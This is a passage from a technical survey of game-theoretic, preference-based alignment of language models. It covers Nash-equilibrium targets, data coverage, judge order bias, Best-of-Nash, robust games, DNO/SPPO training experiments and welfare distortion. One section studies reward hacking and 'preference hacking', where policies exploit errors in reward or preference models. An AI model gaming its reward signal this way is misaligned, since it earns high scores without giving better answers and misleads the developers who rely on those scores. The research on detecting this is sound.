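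Reaching this accuracy takes many judgements even for short lists. With 20 responses there are 190 pairs, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 1,800 independent judgements per pair are enough to estimate every payoff to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That is 340,000 judgements for one prompt. For all 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, the number per pair rises only to about 460,000, but there are roughly 10^999 pairs. A preference model can generalise from the pairs it has seen, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate on strings unlike any in its training data.

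### Which comparisons the data must cover

A cautious developer can manage with less than the full table. Let b(π, y') be the largest plausible error in the estimated payoff of policy π against rival y'. The developer subtracts b from each estimate and picks the policy with the best worst case. A true equilibrium π* was among the candidates, and after the subtraction its payoff against any y' is at least

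M(π*, y') − 2b(π*, y') ≥ −2b(π*, y').

The chosen policy's worst payoff is therefore no lower than −2 times the largest error b(π*, y'), and its gap is at most four times that error. The bound doesn't depend on errors in comparisons between two responses that π* never gives, so we only need enough data to estimate how π* does against every alternative.

This condition, called unilateral coverage, requires the data to cover every case in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other deviates in any way. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places it between uniform coverage of all policies, which is enough but often impractical, and coverage of the equilibrium alone, which is too weak. For example, suppose a dataset compares E only with copies of E, and F only with copies of F. It covers the equilibrium pair whichever response the judges prefer, but every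 comparison is a tie, so the data contain no information about which response wins.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient in zero-sum games. According to *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023), however, the condition is necessary only in the worst case, and in easier games the data need to cover just one well-chosen deviation instead of all of them.

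For a single prompt, let d(y, y') be the probability that a comparison in the dataset shows y against y'. The usual measure of unilateral coverage is the smallest number k for which

π*(y) ≤ k · d(y, y') for every y and y'.

A small k means good coverage. But summing both sides over all y and y' gives n ≤ k, where n is the number of possible responses, so by this measure no dataset covers free text well. The condition is also circular, because checking it requires knowing π*. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) notes that this makes the condition hard to verify in practice.

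A preference model that generalises may need much less data. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) keep every candidate preference model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. They then choose the policy whose worst result across those models and all rival policies is best. Their coverage measure is a model's error on contests between the equilibrium and a rival, relative to its error on the dataset. The measure is small, however many responses there are, if small errors on the dataset guarantee small errors elsewhere.

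Ye and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models. They cite training runs in which the policy's probability for a response averaged more than e^25 times (about 70 billion times) the starting model's. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two models from the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. These figures are indirect evidence, because they measure how far apart policies are rather than how badly a preference model errs when comparing their responses. They are still a good reason to collect new judgements during training, which Ye and colleagues also study. Gao and colleagues conjecture that allowing general preferences makes the stronger coverage condition unavoidable.

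### Judges that favour the first response

More data won't remove a bias in the judge. Let q(y, y') be the chance that the judge picks y when it sees y first. If order doesn't matter, q(y, y') + q(y', y) = 1. If the judge gives the first response an extra 10 percentage points, the sum is 1.2, and the judge picks the first of two identical responses 60% of the time. The payoff table is then no longer skew-symmetric, so the proofs that the game's value is zero and that the same policy can be optimal for both players no longer apply.

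Some developers query each pair in one order and fill in the other by subtraction. This makes the table skew-symmetric but leaves the bias in the margins. Suppose the 100 judges see A before B and C, and B before C. A's margin over B rises from 0.3 to 0.5, B's over C rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and C's over A falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The equilibrium becomes A 0.33, B 0.25 and C 0.42, and under the original margins a rival that always answers C beats it 56 to 44.

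The remedy is to ask in both orders and average:

P̂(y over y') = ½ · [q(y, y') + 1 − q(y', y)].

Averaged over both presentation orders, the estimated probabilities that y beats y' and that y' beats y sum to exactly 1, whatever the bias. Averaging also cancels a bias that adds a fixed amount to the first response's probability, but it doesn't fully remove other biases. For example, if seeing a response first adds 1 to its log-odds, averaging turns a true preference of 80% into about 76%. The majority still prefers the same response, but large and small margins shrink by different proportions, which can shift a mixed equilibrium.

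### Best-of-Nash

Restricting the game to a sample of responses limits the number of pairs. Hosseini and colleagues do this in Best-of-Nash, their linear-program method. For each prompt, they draw N responses from the reference policy μ, use a preference model to compare all N(N − 1)/2 pairs (2,016 for N = 64), and draw the final response from the equilibrium of that small game. They compare each pair in only one order, so any order bias in the preference model remains in the table of preferences.

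Their guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, δ, is the root-mean-square error of the estimated preference probabilities over pairs of responses drawn from μ. The second, U, is the universal coverage, which is one divided by the probability of the rarest response under μ. If N ≥ 4U · ln(2/δ), the gap on the scale of M is at most 6δU (3δU on their scale, which uses P).

With ten equally likely responses and δ = 0.01, the guarantee requires 212 samples and limits rivals to a 65% win rate. U is never smaller than the number of possible responses, so the theorem always requires more samples than there are possible responses.

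The factor U is unavoidable, because the average error can be small even when the error on one pair is large. Hosseini and colleagues prove this with an estimated game in which y₁ narrowly beats every other response and the others tie. In truth, y₁ might beat y₂ by more than estimated, or y₂ might beat y₁. Both possibilities are equally consistent with δ, so no method can do better than to give y₁ half of the probability. Even then, the method's gap can be as large as δU/√2, which is within a factor of nine of the upper bound. They contrast this with a known result for selection by reward, where the loss grows only with the square root of a coverage measure for a single comparison policy.

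In the experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each pair in both orders, and a disagreement between its two verdicts counted as a draw. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference answers, with 100 prompts per dataset and N = 64. "Borda" means picking the sampled response with the highest average win rate against the rest of the sample.

| Dataset | One random sample | Borda | Best-of-Nash |
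|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from sampling many responses and ranking them with a preference model. Solving the game adds one to three points, and each win rate has a standard error of up to five points. Hosseini and colleagues explain that picking the Borda winner and solving the game give similar results because, in 73.8% of samples, the Borda winner also beat every other sampled response, so both methods choose it. They argue that the equilibrium still matters for the remaining samples, but they don't report results for those alone.

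Hosseini and colleagues used a different setup to compare Best-of-Nash with picking the highest-reward response. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model from the same starting model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, and drew 128 responses per prompt. In comparisons with the answer people had preferred, a randomly picked response won 47% of the time, the highest-reward response won 64%, and the Best-of-Nash response won 68%. The last two methods differ in both the type of model and the selection rule. Applying the Borda rule to the same preference model would have separated the effects of these two differences, and on the other datasets that rule accounted for most of the gain.

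A third test started from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which won 34.2% of its comparisons. One epoch of training with Nash-MD raised this to about 41%, and Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% without training. That favours Best-of-Nash at this scale, but it needs extra computation for every prompt, while a trained model generates only one response. Best-of-Nash also can't give a response that the reference policy never produces.

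### Guarding against the worst plausible table

A developer can guard against errors in the estimated preference table by preparing for every table close to it. Ahmed and colleagues let an adversary pick the preference probabilities, but the KL divergences between its probabilities and the estimated ones, summed over all pairs, may not exceed a radius ρ. If the true table lies within that radius, the policy's real result is at least as good as its worst result in the robust game, apart from the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

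A small change in the estimated probabilities can overturn a narrow majority. Reducing a 51% majority to a tie uses 0.0002 of the budget, while reducing a 75% majority to a tie uses 0.14. Suppose there are only two responses, E leads F by 51 to 49, and ρ = 0.01. The true share preferring E could then be anywhere from 44% to 58%. The ordinary equilibrium always answers E, so it could lose 56 to 44. Without a penalty, the robust policy answers E 57% of the time and F 43%, and no rival can win more than 53.5% of comparisons under any table in the set. Robustness therefore removes the jump at 50%, as the penalty towards μ does, but with robustness the mixture depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

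The exact problem is computationally hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the policy, its rival, the adversarial table and a penalty for using up the budget. After T rounds, the average policy falls short of the best robust value by at most a term of order 1/√T plus a remainder. Their conditions force the remainder to be at least ρ/(4τ). Their first experiment uses τ = 0.05 and values of ρ up to 0.4, where the remainder is at least 2. Win rates only range from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is uninformative at that setting without a further assumption that removes the remainder.

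Ahmed and colleagues say that their experiments do not verify any guarantee. The first experiment used 60 artificial cycles of three responses, each with one narrow majority. When the adversary's budget matched the one used in training, the robust policy had a better worst case than the ordinary policy in all 60 cycles, by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points. But the robust policy trained for ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary one when the true disturbance was 0.1 or less.

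In a summarisation test, Qwen-1.5B was trained on the judgements of a preference model called PairRM. Three other language models then compared the robust policy's summaries with those of ordinary Nash-MD. The robust policy won 58% to 73% of comparisons in five of six configurations and 49% in the sixth. This is the more useful result because the judges had no part in training.

### When a few features determine preferences

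Data requirements fall sharply if preferences have a simple structure. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by a known list of d numbers, φ(y), and assume that

P(y over y') = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y') ),

where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric d × d matrix. (They also allow other functions in place of σ.) The formula multiplies each feature of y by each feature of y', weights the products by the entries of Θ and adds them up. It can represent cycles, yet with 100 features there are only 4,950 unknown numbers, however many responses there are. Fitting keeps Θ skew-symmetric by subtracting a matrix's transpose from it and halving the result, the same operation as averaging both orders.

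Their main result is that the gap in a penalised game shrinks with the square of the estimation error. A simple version for a full payoff table shows why. Let π̂ now be the equilibrium of the estimated game with a KL penalty of strength τ, and let π' be the best response to it in the true penalised game. Let X be the payoff of π' and D the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities.

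- In the estimated game π' earns at most zero, so X comes entirely from estimation error. Both tables give π̂ a tie with itself, so errors count only where π' differs from π̂. Hence X ≤ εD.
- The penalty makes X exactly τ · KL(π̂ ‖ π'), which is at least τD²/2.

Together these give X ≤ 2ε²/τ, so the penalised gap is at most 4ε²/τ. With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.004, compared with 0.02 from the 2ε bound. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for many penalties other than KL. This kind of bound does not measure how far the penalty itself has moved the equilibrium from the original one.

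They use this result to bound regret, here the sum over T rounds of how far the policy falls short against its best rival in the penalised game. In the first algorithm, the learner refits Θ each round and plays the estimated equilibrium against an exploratory policy. Its regret grows at most in proportion to

d⁴ · (log T)² / (τλ),

where λ measures how evenly the exploratory responses cover the d features and is at most 1/d. A second bound for the same algorithm grows with √T but doesn't depend on τ. Another algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret grows with √(rT/τ)/λ², where the rank of Θ is at most 2r, so it benefits when preferences depend on a few combinations of features.

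With 100 features, d⁴/λ is at least 10^10, so the first bound is uninformative for roughly the first ten billion rounds, and the second algorithm's theorem requires at least that many rounds. Lee and colleagues support the theory with preliminary numerical experiments. The assumption that developers know the right features in advance is strong for text.

### Whether preference models are harder to exploit

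Hosseini and colleagues suggest that reducing preferences to one number encourages reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers. The structure of the game partly supports this. A reward model that overrates a nonsense response G overrates it against every rival, while a preference model's errors can differ by opponent. Suppose A, B and C each really beat G by 90 to 10, and a preference model wrongly has G beating A and B by 60 to 40 but is right about C against G. G then loses on average to the original mixture of A, B and C, so that mixture is still an equilibrium and never gives G. But if the model has G beating all three by 60 to 40, the equilibrium always gives G, and the estimated gap is zero while the true gap is 1.6.

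That flexibility also gives a preference model more ways to be wrong, since it assigns a number to each pair of responses instead of to each response. Ye and colleagues expect strong optimisation to push the policy towards responses whose comparisons the model gets wrong, as happens with reward models. They found preference models more accurate than reward models trained from the same starting model on the same data. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 80.7% for Gemma-2B-it and from 87.8% to 94.8% for LLaMA3-8B-it, with little difference on chat and safety. But accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure how well a preference model holds up when a policy is optimised against it.

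Formenti and colleagues trained policies to find errors in preference models. One policy answers a prompt, and a second is given that answer and trained to write an alternative on which five preference models disagree as much as possible. On held-out prompts, the trained policies produced more comparisons that both split the preference models and reversed the verdict of the language-model judge standing in for human preferences. Preference models therefore have errors that optimisation can find. However, the policies were trained to produce disagreement rather than a high score, and the experiment did not include a reward model for comparison.

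Best-of-Nash gives weak evidence in the other direction. On TL;DR, its win rate under an outside judge kept rising as the sample grew from 1 to 64, whereas exploitation would have caused a decline. Selection by reward also beat a random sample, by 17 points with 128 responses, so neither kind of model showed clear signs of exploitation under this mild pressure. Best-of-Nash's four-point advantage could come from the preference model being more accurate rather than harder to exploit. A direct test would gradually increase the optimisation against both kinds of model and record when improvement stops under an independent judge. None of these experiments does that, so they don't establish that preference models are safer to optimise against.

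## What training language models towards the equilibrium has shown

The convergence proofs for self-play assume the learner can set each response's probability separately. Developers can change a language model's probabilities only by taking gradient steps on its parameters, so they need a loss whose minimum is the updated policy.

### From an update to a loss

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, derive such a loss from the multiplicative-weights update. With the prompt held fixed, the reward of a response is its win rate against the current policy,

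r_t(y) = P(y over π_t),

and the update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · e^(r_t(y)/β) / Z_t.

Here P is the payoff and β is one divided by the step size. The rescaling factor Z_t is the obstacle, because computing it would require summing over every possible response.

Taking logarithms gives

β · ln( π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) ) = r_t(y) − β · ln Z_t.

Z_t is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts this equation for a response y₂ from the same equation for y₁:

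β · ln( π_{t+1}(y₁)/π_t(y₁) ) − β · ln( π_{t+1}(y₂)/π_t(y₂) ) = r_t(y₁) − r_t(y₂).

Let Δ* stand for the right side, and let Δ_π stand for the left side with a candidate policy π in place of π_{t+1}. Training is now a regression problem: adjust π until Δ_π matches Δ* on many pairs. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) applies the logistic function σ to both quantities and minimises the cross-entropy

−σ(Δ*) · ln σ(Δ_π) − σ(−Δ*) · ln σ(−Δ_π).

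For each pair, this loss is smallest when Δ_π = Δ*. A policy that achieves this on every pair has the right ratio between any two probabilities, and since the probabilities sum to one, it is the updated policy. The pairs can come from any source that covers the relevant responses, including another model, whereas PPO requires new samples from the policy as it changes.

In the example with 100 judges, A wins 46.7% of comparisons against the even mixture, B 48.3% and C 55%. With β = 0.5, the loss for C and A is smallest when C is e^(0.083/0.5) = 1.18 times as likely as A, the ratio that multiplicative weights reached after its first update. For A and B, the loss is smallest when B is slightly more likely than A, although 65 of the 100 judges prefer A. Ordinary DPO on direct comparisons would favour A. DNO's target depends on how often each response wins against the current policy's responses,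 and B wins slightly more often than A because it beats C.

Rosset and colleagues also show that each exact update beats the policy before it. The new policy maximises P(π over π_t) − β · KL(π ‖ π_t), and π_t itself would score 1/2, so

P(π_{t+1} over π_t) ≥ 1/2 + β · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

Monotonic improvement, in which each policy beats its predecessor, doesn't imply progress towards the equilibrium. In the run of multiplicative weights with the 100 judges, every policy beat its predecessor, but the policies circled the equilibrium and their duality gap grew.

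### The version that developers can run

Estimating every win rate accurately would take too many comparisons, so Rosset and colleagues also give a practical version. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from π_t, and add one from a stronger model, the teacher.
2. Have the teacher judge all of them.
3. Keep only the pairs in which one response did much better than the other.
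4. Train on those pairs with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference policy.

The DPO loss for a pair is −ln σ(Δ_π), which is the DNO loss with σ(Δ*) set to 1. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so σ(Δ*) can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues point out that multiplying r_t and β by the same constant brings σ(Δ*) closer to 1 without changing the exact update. They keep only pairs with a wide margin so that the constant doesn't have to be very large. Even then, the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling however much more likely the winner becomes relative to the loser, so the size of the change depends on how long training lasts, whereas under the exact loss it would depend on the size of the win.

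The teacher's judgements take the method further from the game. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 to give each response a numerical score in their experiments, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. If the higher score always wins, there are no cycles and the equilibrium is the response with the top score. The teacher sees the candidates side by side, so a response's score may depend on the others in the set, but that is a weak substitute for comparing each pair. The practical version is therefore close to repeated DPO on fresh samples with a strong judge. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and defend their choices of samples and pairs as ways to approximate the exact loss.

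Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a language model compares each answer with a fixed opponent's. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate meant to remove the effect of length. With GPT-4 Turbo as both teacher and opponent, DNO raised the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 7% to 33%.

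### SPPO, REBEL and INPO

Other methods approximate similar updates with different losses. SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, has the same full name as the SPO of Swamy and colleagues but is a separate method, designed for language models. It doesn't cancel Z_t. With η = 1/β, it replaces ln Z_t with the constant η/2 and fits each response on its own, minimising

( ln( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η · [P(y over π_t) − 1/2] )².

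The constant is a good approximation for small η, because ln Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8 by Hoeffding's lemma. Wu and colleagues prefer SPPO's loss to a loss on differences, which can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the loser's probability falls further. SPPO's loss instead trains the model to make a response more likely whenever it wins more than half of its comparisons.

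REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, cancels Z_t as DNO does, but fits the difference in win rates with a squared error instead of a cross-entropy. INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) seeks the penalised equilibrium without estimating any response's win rate. It draws two responses from π_t, compares them once, and fits the difference of their log-ratios to the result with a squared loss. This works on average because the difference splits into one term for each response, and averaging the results over randomly drawn opponents gives each response's win rate against π_t.

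### The 2023 summarisation experiment

The first test of the game on a language model was small and used models that are now old. Munos and colleagues trained T5 models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, to the same 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on about 76%. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps, starting from the same supervised model.

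The Nash policies differed mainly in the opponent they trained against. Self-play used the current policy, and "best response" used the starting model. Nash-MD used a geometric mixture of the two, with a weight of 0.125 to 0.75 on the starting model. The researchers approximated this mixture by combining the two models' probabilities one token at a time. Another group of policies played against a model whose parameters were a moving average of past ones.

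PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model not used in training, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points. The table gives some of the win rates and the lower bound 4w − 2 on the duality gap, where w is the strongest rival's win rate.

| Policy | Against starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play | Strongest rival among the 14 models | Gap is at least |
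|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% | Nash-MD 0.125, with 59.8% | 0.39 |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% | – | Nash-MD 0.125, with 59.2% | 0.37 |
| Nash-MD 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% | none | 0 |
| Nash-MD 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% | Nash-MD 0.125, with 53.0% | 0.12 |
| Best response | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% | RLHF, with 85.2% | 1.41 |

Nash-MD with a mixture weight of 0.125 beat every other model in the pool, so its gap within the pool is zero. That gap does not measure how it would do against opponents outside the pool. All 14 models came from the same starting model and the same human comparisons, and nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat the winner.

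RLHF, self-play and Nash-MD all beat the starting model about 98% or 99% of the time, but Nash-MD 0.125 beat the other two almost 60% of the time. Comparing the methods only against a common weak opponent would have hidden this difference. The results also contain a possible cycle, in which RLHF beat self-play (51.1%), self-play beat one of the moving-average policies (51.2%), and that policy beat RLHF (51.0%). All three margins are within the sampling error, so the cycle may well be due to chance.

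Munos and colleagues suggest that the best-response policy did badly because it overfitted to the preference model, which they call "preference hacking", but their other results make it more likely that 10,000 steps with shared settings were not enough to optimise it fully. The policy was trained to maximise its penalised win rate against the starting model under the training preference model. It reached 0.933 on that score, while Nash-MD 0.125 reached 0.986. A policy that had exploited the preference model should have scored higher than Nash-MD.

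The comparison with RLHF is also less clear than the 59.8% figure suggests. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult because their method depends on a preference model and RLHF on a reward model, and the quality of those models affects the result. They did not tune the methods heavily, and they present the experiment as an illustration, not as proof that one method is better. The results for different mixture weights are more informative because those policies share a preference model and a penalty. These results support playing against a mixture, as the Nash-MD theory recommends, but they come from a single set of runs.

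### An independent repetition of Direct Nash Optimization

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its published description. They ran the experiments in 2024, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one response and the model being trained wrote five. GPT-4o then scored all six on a scale from 0 to 6. A response with at least 5 points could be the winner in a pair, and the loser had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if GPT-4o had written it. Each round also reused some pairs from earlier rounds.

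The next table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three rounds, with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent. "Offline DPO" trains only on an existing set of other models' responses.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| with offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| with DNO | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
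| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| with offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |
| with DNO | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, for comparison | 23.1% | 18.8% | 1,464 |

DNO therefore improved scores on two more models and beat offline DPO on both. The researchers did not measure the duality gap, but the raw win rates give lower bounds on it under this judge. GPT-4o beat the trained Mistral model 81.5% of the time, so the lower bound on that model's gap is 1.26, down from 1.78 before training. The Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, which gives a bound of 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

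Much of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's preferences, because GPT-4o wrote the teacher responses, scored the training data, judged the benchmark and was the opponent. Tsai and colleagues cite research showing that language-model judges favour models trained on the judge's own output, and do so more strongly than they favour models trained on a related model's output. As a partial check, they replaced GPT-4o as the scorer during training. The Llama model kept 8.4 of its 13.6 points of length-controlled improvement when Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer, and the Mistral model kept 9.5 of 11.7 when Mistral Large was. But GPT-4o still judged the benchmark, and they had no record of which model wrote the teacher responses in those runs.

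The responses also became much longer, and Mistral's were more than five times as long as before. The scoring step didn't control for length directly, although its instructions asked for concise answers. Tsai and colleagues warn that they haven't checked whether the length adjustment works for answers this long.

### Which parts of the method mattered

In a separate set of Llama runs, Tsai and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time:

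| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher always the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

On the length-controlled measure every change costs six to nine points. On the raw measure three of the four variants are within one point of the full method. The case for these components therefore rests almost entirely on the length adjustment, and the full method also produced the longest answers. (The last variant started from a different checkpoint. Compared with a run from that checkpoint, it lost 9.9 length-controlled points and 3.5 raw points.)

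Changing the number of samples per prompt from one to seven moved the length-controlled score by at most 2.1 points, although the number of training pairs ranged from about 6,700 to 68,800. Changing the required margin from one point to five moved the score by at most 2.4 points. The small effect of the margin is surprising if the DPO loss approximates the exact loss well because of the margin filter.

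Each configuration was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Details of the setup seem to matter as much as the components. The run with a two-point margin in the margin test scored 37.7%, while the full method, which uses the same margin, scored 43.9% in the other set of runs. The two sets used different training scripts, and the margin test had a limit on training steps. Switching between two learning rates also changed scores against an older GPT-4 model, either raw or length-controlled, by 5 to 10 points.

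Tsai and colleagues list where the practical method departs from the theory:

- The DPO loss treats each winner as certain, although the exact target can't exceed 0.73 without rescaling.
- A gap of several points on a 0-to-6 scale is not a measured gap in win rates.
- GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or mislabelled them, and it always saw its own response last.
- Five samples cover little of what the model can say, and they go out of date as the model changes during the round.
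- The equilibrium guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, but every test used a single policy.

They also say they did not test how the method handles preference cycles, which were the reason for using a game.

### Teacher, fresh samples or equilibrium

A better benchmark score could come from copying a stronger model, from training on the model's own latest responses, or from aiming at an equilibrium instead of a high reward. Tsai and colleagues found that without teacher responses, DNO scored 37.0%, the same as offline DPO and 5.3 points above the starting model. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two runs used different data and amounts of training, but it provides no evidence that fresh samples alone account for DNO's lead. Rosset and colleagues' results have the same confound, because GPT-4 Turbo both wrote responses and judged them.

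Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train models on 60,000 prompts, with judgements from PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Training raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 points for both models, to 28.5% for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and 38.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A model can therefore improve a lot on this benchmark without learning from GPT-4's responses or verdicts during training.

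SPPO also did better than repeated DPO and repeated IPO on several benchmarks. IPO fits preferences directly, without assuming a score for each response, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated IPO can also approach the equilibrium. Targeting the equilibrium therefore can't explain SPPO's lead over IPO. They attribute the lead to SPPO's loss, which fits each response separately. Their theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy, but their main results are benchmark wins.

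Methods that don't use a game reach similar scores. Tsai and colleagues cite a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on the public leaderboard for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that assumes a score for each response. They also cite 42.6% for INPO, which started from a different Llama 3 8B checkpoint and used no proprietary model in training. The training data differ, so these scores can't show which method is better. But a score around 40% is not evidence in favour of the equilibrium, because SimPO scores at least as high without a game.

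Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of cycles. They kept SPPO as the training method and changed the source of the preferences: a Bradley–Terry reward model, the General Preference Model, or their own model, which adds a cyclic part to a score. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the equilibrium is just the response with the highest reward, so this version is a useful baseline. With Gemma-2-9B-it as the starting model and GPT-4o-mini as the AlpacaEval judge, the length-controlled win rates were:

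| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4% |
| SPPO with Bradley–Terry preferences | 48.8% |
| Their preference model and modified SPPO | 52.2% |

About three quarters of the gain appeared without cycles in the preferences. The remaining 3.4 points reflect two changes, because Huang and colleagues both used a preference model that can represent cycles and altered SPPO so that the weights on the score and the cyclic part change between rounds. In the main experiments, the cyclic part had no weight in the first round and about 42% of its normal weight in the third, while the score had extra weight throughout. With a preference model based on Gemma-2B-it, this schedule scored 1.75 points higher on AlpacaEval than constant weights did. That improvement can't come from representing cycles better, because the schedule gives them less weight. The preference model was also slightly more accurate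 than the alternatives on a test of reward models, which could explain part of the rest. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the duality gap but report only benchmark results.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of COMAL with INPO and iterative IPO controls for more, because COMAL did not have a stronger teacher than the other two did. But all three methods try to find an equilibrium, so COMAL's wins are weak evidence about whether an equilibrium is a better target than a reward.

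These studies trained research models with at most about 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues have published SPPO's code, but Tsai and colleagues found no public implementation of the practical version of DNO. The availability of code does not show whether any developer has used an equilibrium method in a widely deployed model.

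## Whether the equilibrium is the right target: welfare and rival definitions

A developer can't use benchmark scores to decide whether a minimax winner is the right target. The minimax winner's guarantee is about how often it wins comparisons, and a comparison shows which response a judge prefers but not how strongly.

### A weak majority and a strong minority

Suppose a utility from 0 to 1 measures how much a judge benefits from a response. Of 100 judges, 51 get a utility of 0.6 from E and 0.5 from F, while the other 49 get 0 from E and 1 from F. If all vote for the response they prefer, E wins 51 to 49 and the equilibrium is to always answer E. The average utility is then 0.31, compared with 0.75 for always answering F.

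Suppose the strengths are reversed, so that 51 judges give E a utility of 1 and F 0, and 49 give E 0.5 and F 0.6. The votes are the same, but E now has the higher average utility, 0.76 against 0.29. No rule that uses only the votes can choose the option with the higher average utility in both cases, and more judges wouldn't help. A reward model fitted to these votes also scores E higher in both.

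### What noisy choices reveal

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the problem is less severe if judges choose more randomly when they care less. They assume that a judge with utilities u prefers y to y' with probability

σ( β · (u(y) − u(y')) ),

where the inverse temperature β > 0 sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 4.6, a judge picks the better response 99% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, but only 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each judge separately. A reward model instead fits one set of scores to everyone.

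With β = 4.6, F wins 68% of comparisons in the first case above and E wins 69% in the second. The equilibrium now gives the response with the higher average utility in both cases, because the votes of judges with weak preferences partly cancel out.

Gölz and colleagues measure the remaining loss by distortion. For a given population, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the learned policy. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, so a distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. They prove that the distortion of the equilibrium is

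(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.34 at β = 4.6 and 5.0 at β = 10. For large β it is close to β/2, which the paper writes as (1/2 + o(1)) · β, where o(1) vanishes as β grows.

The proof that the ratio never exceeds this value needs only the equilibrium's basic guarantee. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and it flattens as the utility difference grows. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β be the average slope between 0 and β. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

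σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β · (u/4 − ℓv).

Let W(π) be the average utility of policy π, and let π° be the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over judges and responses gives

P(π* over π°) − 1/2 ≤ β · ( W(π*)/4 − ℓ · W(π°) ).

The left side is at least zero, because π* wins at least half of its comparisons with any policy. So W(π°)/W(π*) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the formula above.

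The loss arises because σ flattens as the utility gap grows, so comparisons understate strong preferences. Suppose 10 judges assign utility 0 to E and 1 to F, while 90 assign 0.05 to E and 0 to F. At β = 4.6, E wins 50.2% of comparisons, so the equilibrium always answers E. Its average utility is 0.045, compared with 0.1 for F.

No other method has a lower distortion if each judge makes one comparison and the list of responses is long. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues consider a small minority that gives one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others the same small utility. With the right group sizes, a judge drawn at random is equally likely to prefer either response in any pair. The data then have the same distribution whichever response is special, so no method can identify it better than by guessing.

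If each judge makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns in that judge's choices. The limit still applies to any method that gives a response at most an equal share of the probability if it loses to every other response. The equilibrium is one such method. Asking judges how strongly they feel would add a different kind of information.

### How reward-based methods compare

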